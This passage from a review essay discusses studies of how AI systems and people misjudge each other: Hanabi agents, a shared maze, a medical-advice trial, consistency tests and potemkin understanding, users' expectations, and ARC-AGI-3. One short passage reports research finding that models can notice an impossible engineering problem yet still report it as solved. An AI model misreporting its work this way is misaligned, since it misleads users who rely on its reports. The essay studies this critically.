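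Outer's hints gave slightly more literal information than the other programs' hints, ruling out an average of 39% of the remaining possibilities for the person's hand. But only 43.5% of the cards they pointed to were ready to play, compared with 57% to 59% for the others. When people responded to a hint by playing a card, the play failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% of the time with Full or Intentional. Most likely, people took Outer's hints as suggestions to play, which Outer's rules don't account for. If so, Outer was built on a wrong assumption about its partner, though the assumption came from a programmer and not from training. The recorded games can't prove this explanation, because a habit of playing recently hinted cards would produce a similar pattern.

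Programs can also miss what people mean. The program Full, which tries to interpret hints, played cards that had an average 32% chance of failing if the hints were taken literally. Only 15% of those plays failed, so people's hints apparently carried information beyond their literal meaning. Two other programs, Outer and Intentional, made little use of that information because they almost never played a card unless it was certain to succeed.

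Even the absence of a hint can mean different things to different partners. When people played with each other, cards that no hint had pointed to failed only 22% of the time, compared with the 69% expected from the literal meaning of the hints. When people played with the programs, such cards failed 84% of the time, compared with an expected 72%. A partner that tends to point out playable cards leaves mostly unplayable ones unmentioned, which would explain why these plays failed more often than expected. We don't know why people made these plays.

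It is harder to say how much worse the programs did with people than on their own. The 2017 data contain no games between copies of Outer. In the simulations, another version of Outer averaged 14.4 points out of 25 with a copy of itself, while people and the original Outer averaged 2.9. Fukushima and colleagues don't compare these scores because they haven't tested whether the two versions play alike. The scoring also exaggerates the difference, since a team gets zero if it loses its third life, which happened in 57% of all the games between people and programs. The results for pairs of people also need some caution because they come from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so the players were probably more skilled than most.

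Programs can learn to use the extra meaning in hints. A method called Off-Belief Learning trains a series of agents. The first interprets its partner's past actions as if they were random, so it reads hints almost literally. Each later agent interprets those actions as if the previous agent had chosen them. In games between copies of the same agent, the gap rose from 1.6 points for the first agent to 21.7 for the fifth, and the failure rate fell from 6.3% to 2.4%. These games had no human players, so it is unclear whether the agents and people would understand each other's hints.

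### Sharing a maze with a language model

The partner's situation is much easier to work out in the maze experiment from *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A language model and a person each control an avatar in a five-by-five maze, and the team finishes when either avatar reaches the exit. Only one avatar can move per turn. The model decides whether to move its own avatar or give the turn to the person, with or without suggesting a direction, which the person can ignore. The model receives the whole maze as text, but the person sees only the area around their own avatar.

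The researchers first tested each model alone on 50 mazes that took at least five moves to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol finished every one on the shortest path. They then varied the starting positions in the shared mazes so that the model's avatar was two steps closer to the exit, the distances were equal, or the person's avatar was two steps closer. In every case, the closer avatar was five moves from the exit. The table shows the share of mazes finished within the limit of ten turns, with the average number of turns in brackets (an unfinished maze counts as ten):

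| Model | Alone | Shared, model closer | Shared, equal distance | Shared, person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% (5.00) | 100% (5.15) | 100% (5.00) | 100% (5.45) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% (5.18) | 100% (5.00) | 100% (5.20) | 100% (5.18) |
| Command A+ | 100% (5.32) | 97.5% (5.70) | 100% (5.30) | 87.5% (6.78) |
| Command R | 22% (9.10) | 17.5% (9.68) | 22.5% (9.23) | 45% (8.93) |

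GPT-5.6 Sol always moved its own avatar first when it was closer or the distances were equal. When the person was closer, the model gave them the first turn in 82.5% of games, always with a suggested direction. Games in this condition averaged 5.45 turns, slightly more than the optimal five. But the model's avatar would have needed seven moves from its starting point, so sharing control still saved time.

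The small delay doesn't seem to come from a wrong assumption about the partner. When the person was closer, GPT-5.6 Sol used about 5% of its turns to move its own avatar, and about 7% of the directions it proposed didn't bring the chosen avatar closer to the exit. Together these could account for the whole delay. Players may also have ignored some good suggestions, but the published results don't include how often. The prompt specified that the model's teammate could see only a small area and might not follow its advice, but not that the teammate was a person. So unlike the agents in Overcooked, the model didn't have to discover its partner's main limitation.

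Command A+'s performance dropped more when it had to rely on the person. When it worked alone, 97% of its moves brought it closer to the exit. When the person started closer to the exit, only 82% of the directions it proposed helped the chosen avatar, and it moved its own avatar on 23% of turns. It received the same kind of map in both tests, so missing information from the person can't explain the drop. It may be worse at working out a route from somebody else's position than from its own, but the study didn't test this.

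Command R navigated poorly even alone, finishing only 22% of the mazes. Its teams did better when the person started closer, although it didn't involve the person more often. The players might have found their own way despite its poor advice, or simply benefited from the better starting position.

The human players were four of the paper's authors, who each played 120 games and presumably understood the task better than most people would. The results show whether a model uses a well-placed partner, but they show very little about how ordinary people would cope with its directions.

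### Medical advice from a chatbot

In medical advice, the user usually knows things that the model doesn't. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of everyday medical problems, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each from five options, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be relevant. Each participant received up to two of these cases and imagined having the symptoms.

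The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this control group used a search engine or a trusted website, often that of the National Health Service. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full case descriptions and the same questions directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
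|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

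The control group did just as well as the people who used a model at choosing a course of action, and significantly better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs, which implies that the control group did so a little less than half the time.

The drop from about 95% to less than 34.5% probably overstates how much the interaction between models and users hurt performance. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and the models alone may well have listed more. The question about what to do is a fairer comparison because it had only one right answer. On that question, the models alone averaged 56.3%, about 12 points higher than the people who used them, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for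 Llama 3.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes what happened as a two-way communication breakdown. Part of the problem was what people told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

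The models also made mistakes of their own, and small differences in wording could change their advice. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) gives the example of two people describing the same bleed around the brain, who could not have known that their choice of adjective would matter. One reported a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly sent them to hospital. The other reported the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model told them to lie down in a dark room.

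People often left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned, and missing information can't explain that. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. The trial didn't establish why. Some participants may have distrusted the model, and others may not have realised which suggestion mattered most. One wrote that the AI had seemed "pretty confident".

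Users aren't solely to blame for the missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. A model that gives advice without asking questions treats the first message as if it contained everything relevant, which is arguably a wrong assumption about the user. The trial can't show how much of the problem this caused. To find out, researchers could give doctors the same incomplete messages and see whether they asked for the missing facts.

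Testing the models with simulated users would not have revealed the problem. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose incorrectly. Their success at naming conditions in a given case was unrelated to how well people did. The imitators in Overcooked had at least learned from games between people, whereas these patients followed a prompt that told them to act like someone without medical knowledge.

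The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models may do better. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the company has since retired the model in the study and its current models are significantly better at answering health questions. Ethan Goh of Stanford University adds that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented case. But better medical knowledge alone might not help much, since the older models could already name a relevant condition in nearly every case when given all the facts. A model that prompted users for missing symptoms, or made clear which of its suggestions was most urgent, might help more.

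## Language models and what their users expect of them

The people in the medical advice trial had to decide how far to trust a model after a short conversation. Regular users have more evidence, because they have seen the model answer other questions. But those answers help only if a model that gets one question right usually gets related ones right too. That assumption can fail for language models even on puzzles small enough to check by hand.

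### Three people in three seats

In the same 2024 paper as the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues used their compression and distinction scores to test eight language models on seating puzzles. In each puzzle, three people, A, B and C, sit in a row, and the clues are of the form "A is in seat 1" or "B is two seats away from C". There are six possible orders, and each clue may rule some of them out. The state is the set of orders that remain possible, and a further clue is valid if it fits at least one of them.

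Suppose A, B and C sit in a row of three seats. The clue "B is in seat 2" leaves the orders A-B-C and C-B-A. The clue "A is two seats away from C" leaves the same two orders, because A and C must then have the end seats. Whatever is possible after one clue is therefore possible after the other. A model that accepts "C is in seat 1" after the first clue but rejects it after the second fails the compression test. The paper gives a similar example in which GPT-4 accepted a further clue after one set of statements and rejected it after an equivalent set.

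The researchers sampled 100 states. For each state, they gave the model two equivalent sets of clues and tried five further clues with both. The model failed if its answers for the two sets differed on any of the five. For distinction recall, they used further clues that were possible after one set but not after another, and measured how many of these the model recognized. The models could reason step by step before each answer. They answered in words, so these scores don't depend on a probability cutoff.

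| Model | Accuracy when the clues leave one order | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

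(The paper's text puts every compression score at 0.40 or below, but its table gives 0.53 for the larger Qwen model.)

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one possible order, but it contradicted itself on about four out of five pairs of equivalent clues. The test is strict because each pair gives a model five chances to contradict itself. If these contradictions were independent, a model that was consistent on 73% of individual clues would score 0.21, and one that answered at random would score 0.03. So GPT-4 was probably consistent on most individual clues, but still on far too few for such a simple puzzle.

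Misreading the question could explain some of the low distinction scores. If a model took "valid" to mean that a clue must be true, it would reject many clues that are merely possible. But equivalent sets of clues also have the same consequences, so a model that consistently misread the question this way would still get a perfect compression score.

### An exam written for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) asks when success on an exam is evidence of understanding. An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions on a subject. It works for people because they misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake by asking for a definition.

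To make this precise, the researchers define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant string as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who answers every question in S correctly must therefore understand the concept. But this holds only for interpretations in F_h, the ones people would hold. A model with an interpretation outside F_h could answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin's fake villages. So an exam made for people is a valid test of a model if the model can misunderstand the subject only in ways that people do.

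In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when it has to use the scheme, it produces words that don't rhyme. When the researchers ask about the words, it recognizes that they don't rhyme. A person who misunderstood the scheme would normally get the explanation wrong too.

To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, writing new ones that met extra conditions, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

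The researchers report a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The writing and editing rates are the shares of wrong answers. The researchers doubled the classification rate so that a model that guessed would score 1, which means the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. An online critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, lists rates about half as high for all three tasks, although the researchers describe doubling only the classification rate.

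The critic also objects that the study has no human baseline, which is its most serious gap. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define a concept can also use it, and they support this with examples of mistakes they think people would not make. But some of the tasks look hard for anyone. One is to write a three-by-three payoff table in which all the numbers differ and a specified number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. The critic guesses that people would make fewer mistakes than the models, which seems likely, but without a measurement we can't say how many fewer.

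A definition may also be too easy a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues note that we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until they had applied it a few times. They therefore simulated stricter keystones that required some correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions.

Some of the errors may be disagreements about the right answer. To test the concepts from psychology, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and took the majority view of three psychologists as correct. Six of the seven models had their highest error rate on these posts. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven built to reason at length before answering, misclassified 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of the posts.

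### Wrong in a consistent way, or just inconsistent

A model might misapply a concept because it has a slightly wrong but stable idea of it, or because its answers conflict with each other. To tell these causes apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether its own examples fitted the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. The three reasoning models did much better: o1-mini scored 0.16, DeepSeek-R1 0.04 and o3-mini 0.03.

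The paper concludes that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. This is convincing for GPT-4o but explains little about DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on only about 2% of its own examples, yet it failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks in the main benchmark. Writing an example freely is easier than meeting the benchmark's extra conditions, which may account for part of the difference.

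In another test, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its answers. For instance, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then disagreed with that answer when grading it. The average rate of disagreement was 0.62, again on a scale where guessing scores 1. Reasoning gave no clear advantage, as o1-mini and o3-mini both scored 0.66. The researchers call these figures lower bounds because a model may fail to notice a wrong answer. But the test also counts every disagreement as a misunderstanding of the concept, including any caused by arithmetic slips.

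### Where people expect a model to succeed

Gaps like these would do less harm if users could tell which questions to answer themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make that judgement. They define the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, after the person has seen its answer to another question, x′.

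In their online survey, people first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. The researchers then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of test questions, on subjects such as chemistry, law, moral philosophy and logic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a program on the early responses to pick pairs that were likely to change people's estimates. They collected 18,972 responses in total.

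These inferences are fairly predictable. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the survey and used it to predict whether people would change their estimate on 492 new pairs. Its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random pair that changed people's minds above a random pair that didn't. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right reached 0.60, and GPT-4, with ten examples in its prompt, reached 0.64.

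One participant explained an estimate with "This question is just math, it should know". Mistakes seem to affect people's estimates more than successes do. On random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that an estimate would change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

This way of reasoning is more accurate about other people than about language models. In a smaller survey about chemistry and logic questions, participants saw answers from both people and models. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, they were correct more often about people than about models. We would expect this if exams are a better guide to people's abilities than to models' abilities.

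### When a better model is worse to use

A more capable model can do worse on the questions people give it if they expect the wrong things of it. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

Suppose two users each have 80 arithmetic questions and 10 questions on each kind of calculus. The user of the first model realizes that it can do only arithmetic and doesn't give it the calculus questions. The user of the second model sees it solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do all the mathematics, and gives it every question. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and a question the user doesn't give the model scores zero.

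| | Arithmetic only | Arithmetic and multivariable calculus |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives the model | 80 | 100 |
| Right answers | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 10 |
| Score if c = 0.5 | 80 | 85 |
| Score if c = 20 | 80 | −110 |

The second model can answer everything the first can and ten more questions, but it is worse to use whenever a wrong answer loses more than one point. Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two such models, as long as the stronger one makes some mistake and the weaker one gets something right. Their proof uses a case where the user gives the stronger model only a question it gets wrong, so we can't infer from it how often reversals occur.

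To look for the effect in real models, the researchers compared eight, from Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters, to GPT-4. They estimated people's beliefs with BERT and scored each model by

E[tb + α(1 − t)(1 − b)] / E[t + α(1 − t)]

where t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the estimated belief that the answer will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone for whom a wrong answer costs α times what a right one earns should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). When that threshold was 50%, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569, and Alpaca the lowest, 0.466. When it was 99%, the order reversed, with 0.392 for Alpaca and 0.379 for GPT-4. The paper concludes that larger models can give people false confidence, so that they use them too widely.

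The evidence for this is thin. The gap at 99% is small and depends on estimated beliefs. With a different measure of error, GPT-4 was still the best of the eight at a 95% threshold and became the worst only at 99%.

The formula also gives GPT-4 almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. At a threshold of 99%, α is 99, so almost all the weight falls on wrong answers. The score is then close to the average doubt people have about the questions a model gets wrong, and that average doesn't depend on how many there are. Judging by the scores, people would have been a little over 60% confident, on average, in either model's wrong answers. The scores suggest that GPT-4's mistakes were slightly harder to anticipate than Alpaca's, but not that people would lose more by relying on GPT-4. A direct test of that would let people choose which questions to give each model, then add up the losses from its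 errors.

### Similar failures in 2026

Some newer studies look for gaps between what a model can state and what it does. *PotARCin* (2026) uses ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. Five models had to write the rule as a program, which researchers can run to check, and also classify examples, construct new ones and apply the rule in reverse. *PotARCin* reports that models frequently contradicted rules they had programmed correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time on puzzles from the original ARC set. This low figure isn't surprising, since a wrong answer will usually conflict with a correct rule, but it does rule out the explanation that the models were faithfully following a faulty rule.

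Reasoning before answering doesn't always help. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models noticed when definitions of technical terms had been altered to make them wrong. In 69 of the definitions, no model noticed the error. One altered definition described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but no longer specified that the failure must be in the primary component. In 78 other cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected. This doesn't show that reasoning made the models worse overall, because the count leaves out cases where the reasoning models caught an error that other models missed. More worrying for users, a reasoning model sometimes mentioned the problem in its reasoning and then accepted the definition anyway.

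Something similar can still happen with recent models, according to *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026). Its tests include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5. A user who reads only a model's final report would have no reason to doubt that the problem was solved.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

The taxi models had millions of trips to learn one city from. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar world by acting in it. The player sees a coloured grid and can press keys or click, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. In one game, clicking a green support removes it. Later levels add new rules or combine old ones, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

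By late 2026, the best systems could finish all of the benchmark's public games. A model's performance also depends on its harness, the software that connects it to the game and manages its memory between moves.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) examines recorded games to see how people and models learn the rules. On the benchmark's 25 public games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished 12 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness and all 25 with its Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets the model carry notes forward. The adapter also preserves more of its earlier reasoning and can condense a long conversation.

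Since the model was the same, many of its failures with the standard harness can't come from a basic inability to learn the rules. It may have been forgetting them, since it later abandoned 55 of the 221 rules it had worked out with the standard harness, compared with 4 of 132 with the adapter. This comparison is rough. The adapter's public records contain much less evidence of what the model understood, so some lapses may be missing from them.

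Sixty-four people thought aloud while they played, and the researchers kept the 144 completed games. They compared these with 119 games that Claude and GPT models had completed using three other harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did much of the labelling, and the researchers checked samples of its labels.

| | People | Models with harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the player described a rule only roughly | 50.0% | 14.3% |
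| Information-seeking actions that explored without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Information-seeking actions that tested a proposed rule | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Wrong conclusions about the rules | 15 | 593 |
| Wrong conclusions later corrected | 11 | 451 |

People often managed with a rough idea, such as that an enemy follows the player's path, without working out how far behind it stays. The models were more likely to record exact numbers. People also seem to have explored more freely, but another 35.5% of the models' information-seeking actions had mixed purposes, so the true difference may be smaller than the one in the table.

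In the games the models completed, 142 of their wrong conclusions have no recorded correction, which is more than one per game. A model can therefore finish a game, and appear to understand it, while some of its conclusions about how the game works are still wrong. We can't conclude that people do this less, because the models wrote down their conclusions as explicit claims that the researchers could check, while people don't say everything they think.

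Two of the harnesses also make a model's representation of the world easier to inspect than the taxi models' maps were. Schema has the model write the rules as a runnable program, and OPINE-World checks its rules by replaying earlier moves. A person can read such rules and test them against the game. But replay tests the rules only in situations that have already come up, so a rule could pass every check and still fail in a new one.

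Familiar-looking games may make the task easier. Both people and models sometimes identified a rule before it first took effect, and both used knowledge of other games. One participant took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when the object didn't work as one. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that future benchmarks include rules that contradict such expectations.

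### Old results and current systems

None of these 2026 studies repeats the seating test, so GPT-4's score of 0.21 is evidence about models from 2024, not about GPT-6 Astra. A current model would probably do much better, since it could list all six orders or run a short program to check each clue. A fairer test would use more people and seats, and record whether the model could use tools.

The original rates of potemkin understanding also come from older models. *PotARCin* and the study of software terms found related failures, but on different tasks, so they don't show whether those rates have risen or fallen.

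The survey of users' expectations is the hardest to update, because the users have changed as well as the models. Vafa and colleagues expected inferences to change as people learned more about what language models can do. The survey also showed people only one answer at a time, whereas a regular user may have seen hundreds, most of them good. If mistakes still affect people's expectations more than successes do, users of a model that rarely makes mistakes have few chances to learn where it fails. We can't learn from ARC-AGI-3 whether this happens, because nobody in it has to rely on the model. Researchers could test this by having people watch a model play several games and then predict which of the remaining games it will lose.
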